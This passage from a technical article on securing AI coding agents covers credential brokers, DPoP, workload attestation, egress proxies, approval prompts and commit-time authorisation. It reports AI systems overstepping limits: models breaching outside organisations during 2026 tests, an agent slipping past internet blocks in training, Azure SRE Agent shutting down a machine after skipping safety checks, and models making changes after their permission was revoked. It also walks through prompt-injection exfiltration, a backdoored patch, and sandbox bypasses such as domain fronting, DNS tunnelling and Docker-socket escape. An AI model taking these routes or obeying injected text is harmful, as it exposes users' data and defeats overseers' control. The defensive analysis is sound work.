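With injection, the agent may never encounter an expired credential. The sandbox keeps the same placeholder while the broker replaces the real token behind it, checking each time that the task is still open. If the tools need the credential itself, the broker can check before a long step that the token will last long enough, and issue a new one if it won't. The TTL then has to cover only the longest single step plus a margin, usually much less time than the whole task takes.

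### Tokens that need a private key

Unlike a bearer token, a sender-constrained token works only with proof of a private key that the issuer has bound to it. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, define a standard way to do this over ordinary web requests:

1. The client, here the agent's program, generates a private key and a matching public key.
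2. When it requests an access token, it includes the public key and signs a short message with the private key, which proves that it has both.
3. The authorisation server checks the signature and binds the new token to the public key, for example by putting a hash of the key in the token.
4. For every later request, the client signs a new proof and sends it with the token.
5. The service checks the proof's signature, confirms that its key matches the one bound to the token, and compares the proof with the request.

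The signed part of a proof for creating an issue might look like this:

```json
{
  "jti": "a unique random value",
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://api.example.com/issues",
  "iat": 1791363600,
  "ath": "a hash of the access token"
}
```

The `htm` and `htu` fields hold the request's method and address, so a proof for creating an issue won't work for deleting a repository. `iat` is the time of signing, and the service should accept a proof for only a few seconds or minutes after that. The service can also store each `jti` and reject repeats. `ath` prevents anyone from using the proof with a different token.

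If an agent posts such a token in a public comment, or a service writes it to a log, whoever finds it can't use it without the private key. However, the proof doesn't cover the request's body, so someone who captures a token and a fresh proof could send different content to the same address unless the service rejects repeated `jti` values. The risk is greatest for interfaces like GitHub's GraphQL API, where every query goes to one address.

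An attacker on the same machine is a bigger problem. In Hartman's design, the agent generates the key pair, so the private key may well sit in the same memory as the token. A malicious package that can read one can probably read the other. Hartman acknowledges in the draft that stealing both defeats the binding, but says elsewhere that a thief cannot replay these credentials.

The operator can keep the private key in a security chip or a separate signing program outside the sandbox, so that an attacker can't copy it. Fett and colleagues explain that hostile code in the client can still request proofs while the client is online. The same is true of ssh-agent. But a copied token should become useless once the attacker loses access to the signer, instead of remaining usable for up to one TTL after the compromise ends.

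To get around this, an attacker can request proofs with future dates while still in control and steal them along with the token. The `ath` field makes those proofs useless once the token expires. A service can prevent this attack by requiring each proof to include a nonce, an unpredictable value that the service supplies and periodically changes.

DPoP works only if the service checks the proofs. For services that don't, Hartman's broker checks the proof itself and then injects the real credential. GitHub's installation tokens are bearer tokens, so the coding agent would need a broker like this to use DPoP with GitHub. If a proxy already keeps the GitHub token outside the sandbox and accepts connections only from the sandbox, DPoP adds fairly little. It is more useful when the agent has to hold a minted token and call the service directly.

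### How the agent identifies itself to the broker

The broker must identify the program requesting a credential. If the agent proves its identity with a stored password, an attacker who steals the password can use it to request the agent's other credentials. Workload identity avoids this by having the platform confirm the identity of a program from properties the platform can observe.

SPIFFE, short for Secure Production Identity Framework For Everyone, is a set of standards for such identities. Each program gets a name in the form of a web-style address, and a signed document, called an SVID, that proves the name. SPIRE is the project's own software for issuing them. It has a central server and a helper program on each machine. (SPIFFE calls the helper an "agent", but it has nothing to do with AI.) Based on SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts*, a harness in the cloud would get its identity as follows:

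1. An administrator registers the properties that a program must have to receive a given identity, such as a particular user account.
2. The helper proves to the server which machine it is running on. On AWS, it can send an identity document that AWS issued for that machine, and the server checks the document with AWS.
3. The harness contacts the helper through a local socket. It presents no password or key.
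4. The helper asks the kernel which process is calling and collects facts about it. According to the identity company Cofide, these can include the user account, the location and hash of the program file, and the container image.
5. If the facts match a registered entry, the helper gives the harness the corresponding SVID, which the harness uses to identify itself to the broker.

Checking these facts about the machine and the program is called attestation. A developer's laptop has no cloud provider to confirm its identity, so SPIRE can use a key in the laptop's security chip or a single-use join token instead. Neither method requires storing a long-lived secret in a file that the harness can read.

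The SVID is still a credential, and it usually comes with a private key in the program's memory. In Hartman's design it lasts for the agent's session, one hour by default, and the agent must pass attestation again to get another. The SVID needs as much protection as the token, because a token bound to an identity is only as safe as the procedure for issuing that identity.

The registered properties therefore have to be specific enough to distinguish the harness from other processes. If they specify only a user account and a container image, a malicious test script in the same container gets the same identity as the harness. A hash of the program file is stricter, but if the harness is a Python script, the hash is of the Python interpreter and is the same for every other script that uses it.

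If the harness runs on the host and its commands run in a microVM, the operator can keep the socket out of the microVM. A proxy that serves only one microVM may not need an SVID from inside that microVM, because the host can already trace each request to the virtual network connection it came through.

Attestation provides evidence about which program is running, where it runs and, according to CNCF's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*, how someone provisioned it there. It doesn't cover what the program has read. When the stranger's comment misleads the coding agent, the harness still has the same file, hash and user account, so it passes attestation and can collect a new SVID every hour. The broker would identify the agent correctly but couldn't detect that a stranger wrote its instructions.

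Attestation can keep a thief on another machine from obtaining an SVID there, but it can't stop malicious code from copying one that the harness already holds. If the code got the SVID and its private key out of the sandbox, and the broker accepted outside connections, the thief could pose as the agent from anywhere until the SVID expired.

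## Outbound network policy: limiting where the agent can connect

A thief on another machine can use a stolen SVID or token only after it leaves the sandbox. An outbound network policy, often called an egress policy, limits which connections programs in the sandbox can open. A default-deny policy blocks every connection except those to destinations on an allowlist. The address in the stranger's comment isn't on the allowlist, so the coding agent can't upload files there even if the model follows the comment's instruction.

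The list for this task only needs to include GitHub and the project's package registry. The harness runs on the host, so commands in the microVM don't need to reach the language model, and fixing the bug doesn't involve the staging cloud.

A policy that allows everything except known bad destinations can miss risky uploads to ordinary websites. Azure SRE Agent, for example, uploaded a screenshot to a free text-recognition service that probably wouldn't have been on anyone's blocklist. Microsoft considers the agent's chain of thought perfectly reasonable, but a different image could have contained a customer's data, which might then have sat in the logs of a company Microsoft had never vetted. A default-deny policy blocks the upload without anyone having to anticipate it.

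### Asking programs to use a proxy, and leaving them no other route

The easiest way to send traffic through a proxy is to set environment variables such as `HTTP_PROXY` and `HTTPS_PROXY`. Most command-line tools read them and connect to the proxy instead of the website, but nothing forces a program to do so. *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy*, by the developer simedw, gives a short Python script that opens its own connection and posts data straight to a website. A malicious package can do the same, and so can a legitimate program whose author didn't know about the convention.

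To make the proxy compulsory, the operator has to remove every other route in a way the agent can't reverse. On Linux, the operator can do this with a network namespace, which gives a group of processes its own network interfaces and routing table. The namespace can have no outside connection except a single channel to the proxy, so programs in it have no other route out.

An outbound network policy can easily leave gaps. simedw first considers a Docker network whose containers can reach each other but not the internet, with the proxy attached to both this network and one with internet access. A container on such a network can still look up names through Docker's resolver, connect to other ports on the proxy's container and perhaps reach services on the host. Firewall rules written for IPv4 also leave a gap, because they don't apply to IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing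 system.

In production, simedw's team therefore adds firewall rules on the host for each agent's run. The rules allow connections only to the proxy's address and port. They drop UDP, the protocol that most name lookups use, and ICMP, the protocol behind `ping`, because both can carry data out. They also block access to the host's other services, and the team turns IPv6 off. The environment variables stay in the container to help ordinary programs find the proxy, but security no longer depends on them.

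This arrangement works only if code in the sandbox can't change the host's firewall, so the container must not have administrative rights over the host's network. A microVM makes that easier to guarantee. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, an agent in Docker Sandboxes can act as an administrator inside its virtual machine, but the proxy that enforces the network policy runs on the host. All outbound TCP traffic, which includes most web requests, passes through the proxy. Docker blocks ICMP and turns UDP off by default.

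Docker also applies its network policy to programs that ignore the proxy settings, using a transparent proxy that intercepts their connections. Programs that follow the settings connect to a forward proxy, which applies the same policy and also adds credentials for AI services. The transparent proxy doesn't add these credentials, so programs that ignore the settings can't use them.

### Claude Code's socket and OpenShell's rules for programs

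Claude Code's sandbox gives commands no direct network access. Their requests can leave only through a Unix domain socket, a channel between processes on the same machine, which leads to a proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy compares the requested host name with a list of allowed domains. If the domain isn't listed, Claude Code asks the user, who can refuse, allow it once or allow it permanently. An administrator can turn these questions off, in which case the proxy blocks unlisted domains.

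The restrictions cover every program that a sandboxed command starts, but Anthropic's *Sandboxing* explains that they apply only to shell commands. Claude Code's own web-fetching tool and its MCP servers follow the harness's permission rules instead, so a developer who removes a domain from the sandbox's list also has to check that those tools can't reach it.

Network restrictions also depend on file restrictions. Anthropic says that an agent with an open network could send out SSH keys, while an agent with unrestricted access to files could escape the sandbox and regain the network. Access to local sockets can bypass both restrictions. One Claude Code setting lets sandboxed commands use chosen sockets, and Anthropic warns that allowing Docker's control socket effectively gives those commands access to the host. A command could use that socket to start a container outside the sandbox with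 an open network connection.

OpenShell's proxy checks the calling program as well as the destination. According to NVIDIA's *What is the best way to prevent any AI agent traffic* (2026), it refuses any connection without a matching rule and logs the host, port, program and reason. For the coding agent, one rule could let `git` reach GitHub and another could let the package manager reach the registry. A test script that tried to contact GitHub directly would fail because the GitHub rule covers only `git`.

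Program rules are useful against malicious code that does its own networking, but a hostile script can also run `git` and choose the arguments. They are weaker still when many scripts share one interpreter. For example, the package manager npm runs on Node.js, so a rule that identifies npm by its program file may also cover every JavaScript test in the project.

An OpenShell policy can allow agent traffic to third-party servers such as GitHub, so NVIDIA's claim that OpenShell prevents such traffic is too strong. For calls to a language model, however, OpenShell can send requests to a backend that the user runs, and the policy can then leave out the hosts of outside model providers.

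### What a rule can check

A more detailed network rule can better separate legitimate requests from harmful ones, but the proxy has to read more of each request to apply it.

| Level | Example for the coding agent | What the rule can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Address and port | Allow GitHub's current addresses on port 443 | Use of any other site at those addresses |
| Host name | Allow `api.github.com` | Requests to any repository or account there |
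| Method and path | Allow reading issues in `web-shop` | Harmful requests whose details are in the body |
| Request body | Allow a push only to `fix-login` | Bad code in a push to that branch |

Address rules are easy to enforce, but they work poorly for large public services. GitHub and the main package registries use many addresses that change often, according to Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent network integration (preview)*. If the operator's list is out of date, the agent can no longer connect to them. Many unrelated websites also share addresses, so an overly broad list lets the agent reach sites that nobody chose to allow.

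Host-name rules avoid that upkeep. When a program asks a proxy for an encrypted connection, it gives the website's name before the encryption starts, so the proxy can check the name without decrypting anything. Claude Code's built-in proxy works this way. The weakness is that the sandboxed program supplies the name. Anthropic warns that a program may get around the check through domain fronting, where it names a permitted site when it connects, then asks for a different site inside the encrypted connection. This works when one provider's servers handle both sites and the provider doesn't block the technique. On the same page, Anthropic also says that sandboxed commands can't contact any domain the user hasn't explicitly allowed, but the warning is more accurate.

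To check the method, path or body of an encrypted request, the proxy has to decrypt it using a local certificate authority, as in the earlier `git push`. The method shows whether a request reads or changes something. A rule that allows only reading stops an agent from changing data, but it doesn't stop every leak, because a URL can contain data. Because simedw's proxy reads the body, it can block writes to private repositories, replace the model name in a request and count how much each customer uses.

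Decrypting traffic tends to break programs, because different languages look for trusted certificates in different places. simedw lists five environment variables that have to point to the right file. If one is missing, some program will report a certificate error, and an agent may respond by turning off certificate checks. The agent remains in the sandbox, but the change may end up in the code it writes, and the company's product would then accept a fake certificate. Other programs accept only specific certificates chosen in advance, a practice called pinning, and may reject the proxy's certificate even if the operator has set everything up correctly.

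Language model services often send text as they generate it, and simedw found that if the connection failed partway through a long reply, Anthropic's software library waited indefinitely for the rest. The team had to make the proxy send an error message before closing the connection.

The certificate authority's private key also needs protection. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) describes creating a new authority for each sandbox, so a stolen key would let someone impersonate websites to only one sandbox.

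An operator doesn't have to decrypt all outbound traffic. A host-name rule is probably enough for a site that only publishes documentation, but not for a service where anyone can open an account and upload files, such as GitHub or most package registries.

### Name lookups, internal addresses and redirects

Before a program connects to `example.com`, it normally sends a query for the site's address to a resolver through DNS, the internet's system for looking up names. The resolver may have to forward the query to a server that the domain's owner runs. The name in the query can contain data, so a program in a sandbox that allows lookups of any name can send information out even if it can't open a web page.

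simedw's team removes name lookups from the sandbox altogether. The container has a file with the proxy's own address, and the proxy looks up every other name. Some programs, including Claude Code, need a setting that tells them to leave lookups to the proxy. Docker Sandboxes instead has an internal resolver that applies the network policy to each query.

Another reason for the proxy to do the lookup is that whoever controls a domain can point it at an address inside the company's network, or change the address between the check and the connection, a technique called DNS rebinding. simedw's proxy refuses a connection if any address it finds for the name is private or local. Otherwise, it connects to the exact address it checked, so a later change has no effect. If the agent needs one internal service, such as a test database, the operator can make an exception for that address without opening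 the whole private network.

The address 169.254.169.254 needs particular care because AWS virtual machines can use it to reach the metadata service, which provides information about the machine, including temporary credentials for its role. A sandboxed program that reaches this service can get a working cloud credential without going through the broker. The request never crosses the public internet, so rules that cover only internet traffic may miss it.

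A redirect, which is a website's reply telling the client to fetch a different address, can also take a request to an unlisted host. If the program in the sandbox follows the redirect, its new request goes through the proxy and is checked as usual. If the proxy follows redirects itself, it has to repeat the check, and it must not send the injected credential to the new host. Some services can also fetch web addresses from their own servers, where the sandbox's rules don't apply. For Claude Cowork, Anthropic blocks the request headers that would allow its API to do this.

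### Why brokers and network rules need each other

A broker can check only the requests that reach it. If the sandbox has a direct route out, a program inside it can bypass the broker and use a password taken from a repository or an injected instruction.

Network rules can close the direct route, but they can't stop a leak through a host that the agent has to reach. Claude Cowork's allowlist included `api.anthropic.com`, because the product can't work without Anthropic's API. Someone outside Anthropic reported an attack that used this host to get data out. In that attack, a malicious file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the workspace and uploaded them with that key. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on its allowlist, and the files went to the attacker's Anthropic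 account.

The attack didn't use any of the user's credentials, so keeping those credentials outside the sandbox couldn't have prevented it. Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. It now suggests thinking of each entry as permission to use every function at that domain, which in this case included uploading files to anyone's account.

Anthropic's fix is a proxy inside the virtual machine that decrypts traffic to its API. The proxy passes only requests with the session token that the virtual machine received at the start, and rejects any other key. Anthropic put the check there because its servers can't tell Cowork's requests from those of other customers. That rules out the servers, but it doesn't explain why the check has to run in the same virtual machine as the agent's code. A proxy on the host could identify the virtual machine from its network connection,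 and would also be out of reach of code that gained administrator rights inside the virtual machine.

A proxy that injects credentials can achieve much the same result by overwriting the authentication header on every request to a permitted host. If an injected instruction supplies the attacker's key, the proxy replaces it with the user's own, so the upload goes to the user's account, where the attacker normally can't read it. An advantage of rejecting the request instead is that the failure can alert someone to the attempt.

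Overwriting works only if it covers every place where the service accepts a credential. In Cloudflare's example for GitHub, the code outside the sandbox copies the request and sets a header called `x-auth-token`. GitHub reads tokens from the `Authorization` header, which the code doesn't change, so an attacker's token there would still reach GitHub. The example is only meant to illustrate injection, but a developer who copies it should remove every credential that came from the sandbox before adding the real one. Some services also accept keys in the web address or the request body, so the proxy has to remove or replace those too. In Docker Sandboxes, the transparent proxy doesn't add credentials for AI services, so an attacker's key would presumably stay in any request sent through it.

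For the coding agent, the rules might be:

- For GitHub, the proxy removes any credential from the sandbox and adds a token that covers only `web-shop`. It refuses requests to gists and to other repositories.
- For the package registry, the proxy allows downloads and removes credentials. Without this rule, a malicious script could publish the company's code as a package from the attacker's own account.
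- The proxy refuses everything else. The firewall blocks traffic that tries to go around the proxy, including name lookups and requests to the metadata address.

The operator can tighten these rules as the task proceeds. In an example from Cloudflare, a sandbox can reach GitHub and npm's website while it installs packages, and a second rule then blocks all web requests. This suits a test suite that doesn't need the network. Installation is still risky, because malicious packages often run their scripts at that point, while the sandbox can still reach both hosts. The coding agent would also need GitHub again later to push its fix.

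simedw's team sets the rules for each run through a short-lived token in the proxy's address. The token identifies the customer and the run's permissions, and the proxy checks it on each new connection. The agent can read this token, so it has to be worthless outside the sandbox and must not grant more than the run needs.

Even with these rules, the agent can publish information anywhere its token lets it write. If `web-shop` is a public repository, anyone can read a secret that the agent puts in the text of a pull request.

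### Default settings

Default-deny is a common recommendation, but some products leave it off until the operator chooses it.

| Product | Outbound access with default settings | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Azure SRE Agent | Any internet address | Select Limited or Azure VNet |
| Claude Code | Commands run without the network sandbox | Turn on the sandbox and make it mandatory |
| Cloudflare Sandboxes | No allowlist until the developer sets one | Set `allowedHosts` |
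| Docker Sandboxes | A preset list of domains | Shorten the list |
| OpenShell | Only what the policy lists | Keep the policy narrow |

Microsoft's descriptions of Azure SRE Agent disagree about whether outbound access is restricted by default. Microsoft's August 2026 article calls outbound access "default-deny" and says a request to the text-recognition service can no longer leave. But its documentation on network integration says the agent can reach any internet endpoint by default, and recommends that setting only for development and testing. Microsoft's *Configure Network Controls*, as it stood on 24 August 2026, also marks "Unrestricted" as the default.

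The most likely explanation is that the article describes what the platform can enforce, while the documentation describes the default settings. Microsoft doesn't say so, and one of the pages may be out of date. A customer should assume that a new agent can still send a screenshot anywhere, and choose a stricter mode before giving it real data.

The "Limited" mode blocks connections to any host that isn't on the customer's list. The "Azure VNet" mode sends traffic through the customer's own virtual network and applies that network's existing rules. If those rules allow all outbound traffic, the customer gets better logs but little extra protection. Administrators can also let traffic to MCP servers, package registries or GitHub bypass the network. Microsoft calls these exceptions a temporary aid for customers whose firewalls can filter only by address. While the feature is in preview, traffic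 from connectors, which link the agent to other services, always stays outside the virtual network.

In Claude Code, the user has to turn on the sandbox. If it can't start, perhaps because a Linux package is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it. That lets a developer keep working, but on an unattended machine the warning may go unread. Setting `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` to `true` makes the failure to start an error instead. `allowUnsandboxedCommands` controls whether Claude may ask to retry a failed command outside the sandbox. An operator who relies on the network rules should set it to `false` and check the list of commands that always run outside the sandbox.

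### Tests and training runs that reached outside systems in 2026

In 2026, several AI companies found that their models had reached outside systems during tests or training. Many of these tests asked a model to attack computers, often with its usual safeguards removed, so they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary coding agent would reach outside systems. They are better evidence of how network boundaries fail.

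OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July, models under internal evaluation compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The boundary failed at an internal package service that the sandboxes could reach and that had internet access. Many companies use such a service so that sandboxes can install packages without an open internet connection. The design is sensible, but the service becomes part of the boundary and needs its own outbound rules.

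On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026), a misunderstanding with the testing company Irregular had left supposedly isolated test systems connected to the internet. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, in records its first search had missed.

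Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI also compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular, and that the companies blamed a misconfiguration. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that some of its test environments unintentionally had internet access. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) reports that an overly broad allowlist was at fault in a test of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

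The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave agents network access in its tests. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5.6 Sol model took two unsanctioned actions in tests where nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions online in another of the institute's tests.

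On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was meant to have no live internet access contacted a public chatbot during a training run. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes this to a gap in how name lookups were filtered, and says that OpenAI has since added blocking at two independent layers. OpenAI also paused training and other tool-based use of its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further.

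Detection was slow in several of these cases. An OpenAI team had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant it was. In September, a person acknowledged the alert, but nobody stopped the run for about two and a half hours. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's first disclosure hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them. A log of refused connections would not have been enough, because the important connections succeeded. Operators also need an alert for any successful connection to a destination that isn't on the list, and someone with the authority to stop the agent.

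In the tests with Irregular, Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but the network was open. Before giving an agent a task, an operator can check the boundary by trying, from inside the sandbox, to reach a server they control. The test should try the server's name and its address, over IPv4 and IPv6, with and without the proxy settings. It should also look up an unlisted name and request the cloud metadata address. Every attempt should fail, and the operator should repeat the test whenever the network, the proxy or the list changes.

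## Misuse of authority that was properly granted

Suppose the network rules hold, so the coding agent can reach only GitHub and the package registry, and the proxy adds a token that covers only `web-shop`. The stranger now posts a different comment, blaming the bug on an overly strict password check and offering a patch. The patch fixes the bug but also makes the login page accept a second password that the stranger knows. The agent applies it and pushes the result to `fix-login`. The token is valid and the agent may write to that branch, so the proxy and GitHub both accept the push.

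### The confused deputy

The stranger had no right to change `web-shop` but got a program with that right to do it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the case that gave this problem its name. A compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system found that the compiler was allowed to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

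Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who started it and its own licence. When the compiler opened a file, it could not specify which authority applied. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies an object and permits its use. The user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing file would not have a capability for it.

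A broker that adds a valid credential to every GitHub request repeats Tymshare's mistake, because the sandbox names the repository and the broker supplies the authority to change it. Azure SRE Agent's single-use handles are close to capabilities, since each works only for one approved destination and operation. Tymshare's compiler code kept the statistics and the debugging output separate, so it could have used the right capability for each. But capabilities solve only part of the agent's problem, because a model receives the developer's request and the stranger's comment in one conversation and may not be able to tell which of them a push serves. A capability for `fix-login` limits any damage to that branch but doesn't prevent it.

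### Azure's shutdown and the caller's authority

An agent can also misuse its authority without an attacker. Azure SRE Agent had a valid credential when it shut down a virtual machine after only three of its five safety checks, but it should have stopped and asked someone once the logging service failed. Microsoft adds that the command took a path that the approval policy didn't intercept, so nobody had a chance to refuse it. Even with an approval step, the approver would have needed to know that two checks were missing.

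Teams share Azure SRE Agent, so a user with few permissions could use it to do things they aren't allowed to do themselves. Its memory is also shared, so a junior user could teach the agent that a certain alert always calls for a restart, and the agent might act on that weeks later in an administrator's session.

Under Microsoft's rule, the environment may narrow a caller's authority, but the agent may never widen it. Before the model starts reasoning, the platform applies this rule by using the caller's role to determine which tools to load, what the sandbox can reach, which memories the agent can read or change, which credentials the proxy may add and which actions need approval. Readers can watch the agent but not direct it. Users can chat with it but can't change its shared behaviour. Operators can manage shared settings, but only administrators can approve high-privilege actions or delegate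 that power.

This applies the user's part of the intersection rule to memory and tools as well as credentials. It should stop people from using each other's permissions through the agent, although Microsoft reports no tests of it. It wouldn't have prevented the shutdown, which needed no extra authority. An administrator's agent that reads a poisoned log line would also keep the administrator's authority.

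### Asking a person first

The simplest safeguard is to have a person approve each risky action. In production, Azure SRE Agent can currently read without approval, needs approval to make changes, and can't delete anything. Microsoft considers this safe but too blunt, since it treats every change alike. If each meaningful action needs approval, people are still operating the system themselves.

People also stop reading what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through a coding session, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous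 command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

The experiment probably understates what a careful engineer would catch, because the testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing these prompts with its classifier. The drop during a session is harder to dismiss, because testers had as little at stake at the start of a session as at the end.

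Frequent prompts also lead people to turn them off. By June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules covered any Python or Node script. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents. Plans give people more to disagree about, and people probably also pay more attention to one substantial decision than to many small ones. But Microsoft points out that if a person approves only the plan, everything after it runs unchecked.

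### Classifying actions by risk

Microsoft is building a guard that decides which actions to refer to a person. It runs outside the agent's reasoning loop and scores the operation, its target and the evidence for it. The guard would let the agent restart a disposable test machine that has clearly stopped responding, because the risk is low, but would refer the shutdown of a critical production machine to a person if a safety check were missing. Microsoft calls the guard the least settled part of its design and gives no results.

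Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports figures for a two-stage classifier already in use. A fast filter that leans towards blocking gives a yes-or-no answer, and a model then reasons about whatever the filter flags. Together, the two stages blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees. They let through 17% of overeager actions, but that sample contained only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

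In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" hasn't asked for a force-push, which overwrites a branch's history on the server. Anthropic hasn't found a change to the classifier's prompt that fixes this without drawbacks that outweigh the benefit.

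The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and the output of its tools, so that neither the agent's arguments nor malicious text in a web page can persuade the classifier to allow an action. But this also removes evidence. In Azure's case, such a classifier would receive the instruction about five checks, the commands for them and the shutdown command, but not the logging service's error message, which would be in the removed output.

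Microsoft's guard is supposed to weigh evidence, so it has to either read text that an attacker may have influenced or gather the evidence itself. Ordinary code seems better than a model for a fixed list of checks. A small program outside the sandbox could run the five checks and shut down the machine only if every one passed.

Anthropic's classifier would probably never properly check the stranger's patch. Auto mode lets Claude edit files inside the project without consulting the classifier, because people can review the edits through version control. The classifier's default rules also exempt pushes to the session's working branch. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a stress test in which auto mode had a false-negative rate of 81% across 128 scenarios. Many risky changes bypassed the classifier through file edits. The scenarios were deliberately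 ambiguous, so the figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, but it shows how much a miss rate depends on the actions tested.

Injection tests also provide little evidence about the classifier. The testing company Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to inject instructions into Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. But Anthropic reports an average success rate of only 0.09% with permission checks bypassed, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop.

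### Binding permission to one exact action

Even a good approval decision doesn't help if the agent then does something other than what the person or classifier approved. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security flaws that vendors had fixed in Claude Code, the code editor Cursor and the agent OpenClaw. In 12 of them, the approval had never covered what the product executed. Cursor, for instance, showed users a command but hid its arguments. In the other five, something changed after the approval. For example, OpenClaw would run an approved script even if someone had rewritten it since the user approved it. Thirteen of the 17 flaws come from OpenClaw, so the collection can't show how common each kind is across products.

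These gaps matter because a brief permission can have lasting effects. If the developer withdraws approval for a release after it has gone out, customers still have the new software. A check is useful only up to the moment when the service makes a change permanent, which Santos-Grueiro calls the commit. (This is different from a git commit, which records a version of the code.)

Suppose the developer approves merging `fix-login` into `main`. Applied to this merge, Santos-Grueiro's five conditions would be:

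| Condition at the commit | For this merge | What could change after approval |
|---|---|---|
| A live grant | The approval stands and covers this merge | The developer withdraws it |
| Current premises | `main` is at the version the developer looked at | A colleague merges other work |
| Completed dependencies | The required tests have finished | Someone restarts the tests |
| An exact binding | The request names the approved repository, branches and code version | The agent pushes more code to `fix-login` |
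| An eligible path | The task is still open | The developer cancels the task |

A single approval has to meet all the conditions. If J stands for an approval with its supporting evidence, the rule on the first line below is safe and the one on the second is not:

∃J ∀condition: J meets the condition
∀condition ∃J: J meets the condition

For example, a manager gives approval 3 when a support ticket is at version 7. The ticket moves to version 8, and the manager gives approval 4 for that version but then withdraws it. Approval 3 is still live but applies only to version 7. A service using the second rule combines approval 3's live status with approval 4's matching version, and makes a change that nobody has authorised. This error appears only in cases that Santos-Grueiro constructed, not in the 17 flaws.

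The check and the change also have to be one indivisible step, such as a single database transaction, or the owner could withdraw the approval between them. If one service holds the approvals and another makes the change, a single step isn't possible. Instead, the approval service issues a single-use reservation for the exact change, and the other service consumes it when making the change. The reservation can remain valid until it expires, even if the owner withdraws the approval. If it lasts for time τ and each service's clock is off by at most ε, the change can happen up to τ + 2ε after the reservation was issued.

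Santos-Grueiro also tested what models do when they lose permission partway through a task. Five models worked on 18 tasks that involved lasting changes to local services. The prompt allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. During the task, the owner withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. The table counts how often the model completed the task through an unauthorised change, out of 36 runs unless it gives another total:

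| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's API refused many of its requests under a cybersecurity rule. In more than half of the runs in the first column, the models had no way to discover the change, so that column shouldn't count entirely against them. The stronger models nearly always respected a notice. A tool for checking the status helped only if the model used it, which GPT-5.6 Sol usually did.

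A service that checked authority at the commit let no unauthorised change through, but this was guaranteed because the service and the scoring used the same rule. A coding experiment shows more about what agents do after a refusal. GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models fixed old bugs in a real software library and published their work, but the owner silently revoked permission to publish to production. A service that checked only the code's version accepted all 12 unauthorised releases. A service that ran the full check accepted none, and in 11 of 12 runs the agent published to staging instead, as its instructions allowed.

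CommitGate, the software that selects a valid approval, added less than a millisecond on average to a process that takes about 50 ms. Refusing legitimate work is a bigger problem than the delay. When 16 workers prepared changes to the same record at once, only one succeeded, because its change made the other approvals outdated. If the rule covers the whole record, even an edit to an unrelated field can block an approved change.

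### Certificates and request codes

*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) applies a similar check to cloud infrastructure. An admission service evaluates the agent's proposal, such as opening one port in a firewall, and signs a certificate for it. The certificate records the operation, target, parameters and state of the system at that time. It also has an expiry time, a policy version, a revocation number and a single-use value.

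When the agent asks to make the change, the broker checks the signature and compares the request with the certificate. It confirms that the certificate is current and unused, that the policy and revocation numbers still match, and that the system hasn't drifted too far from its recorded state. The broker obtains a short-lived credential and makes the change only after these checks pass.

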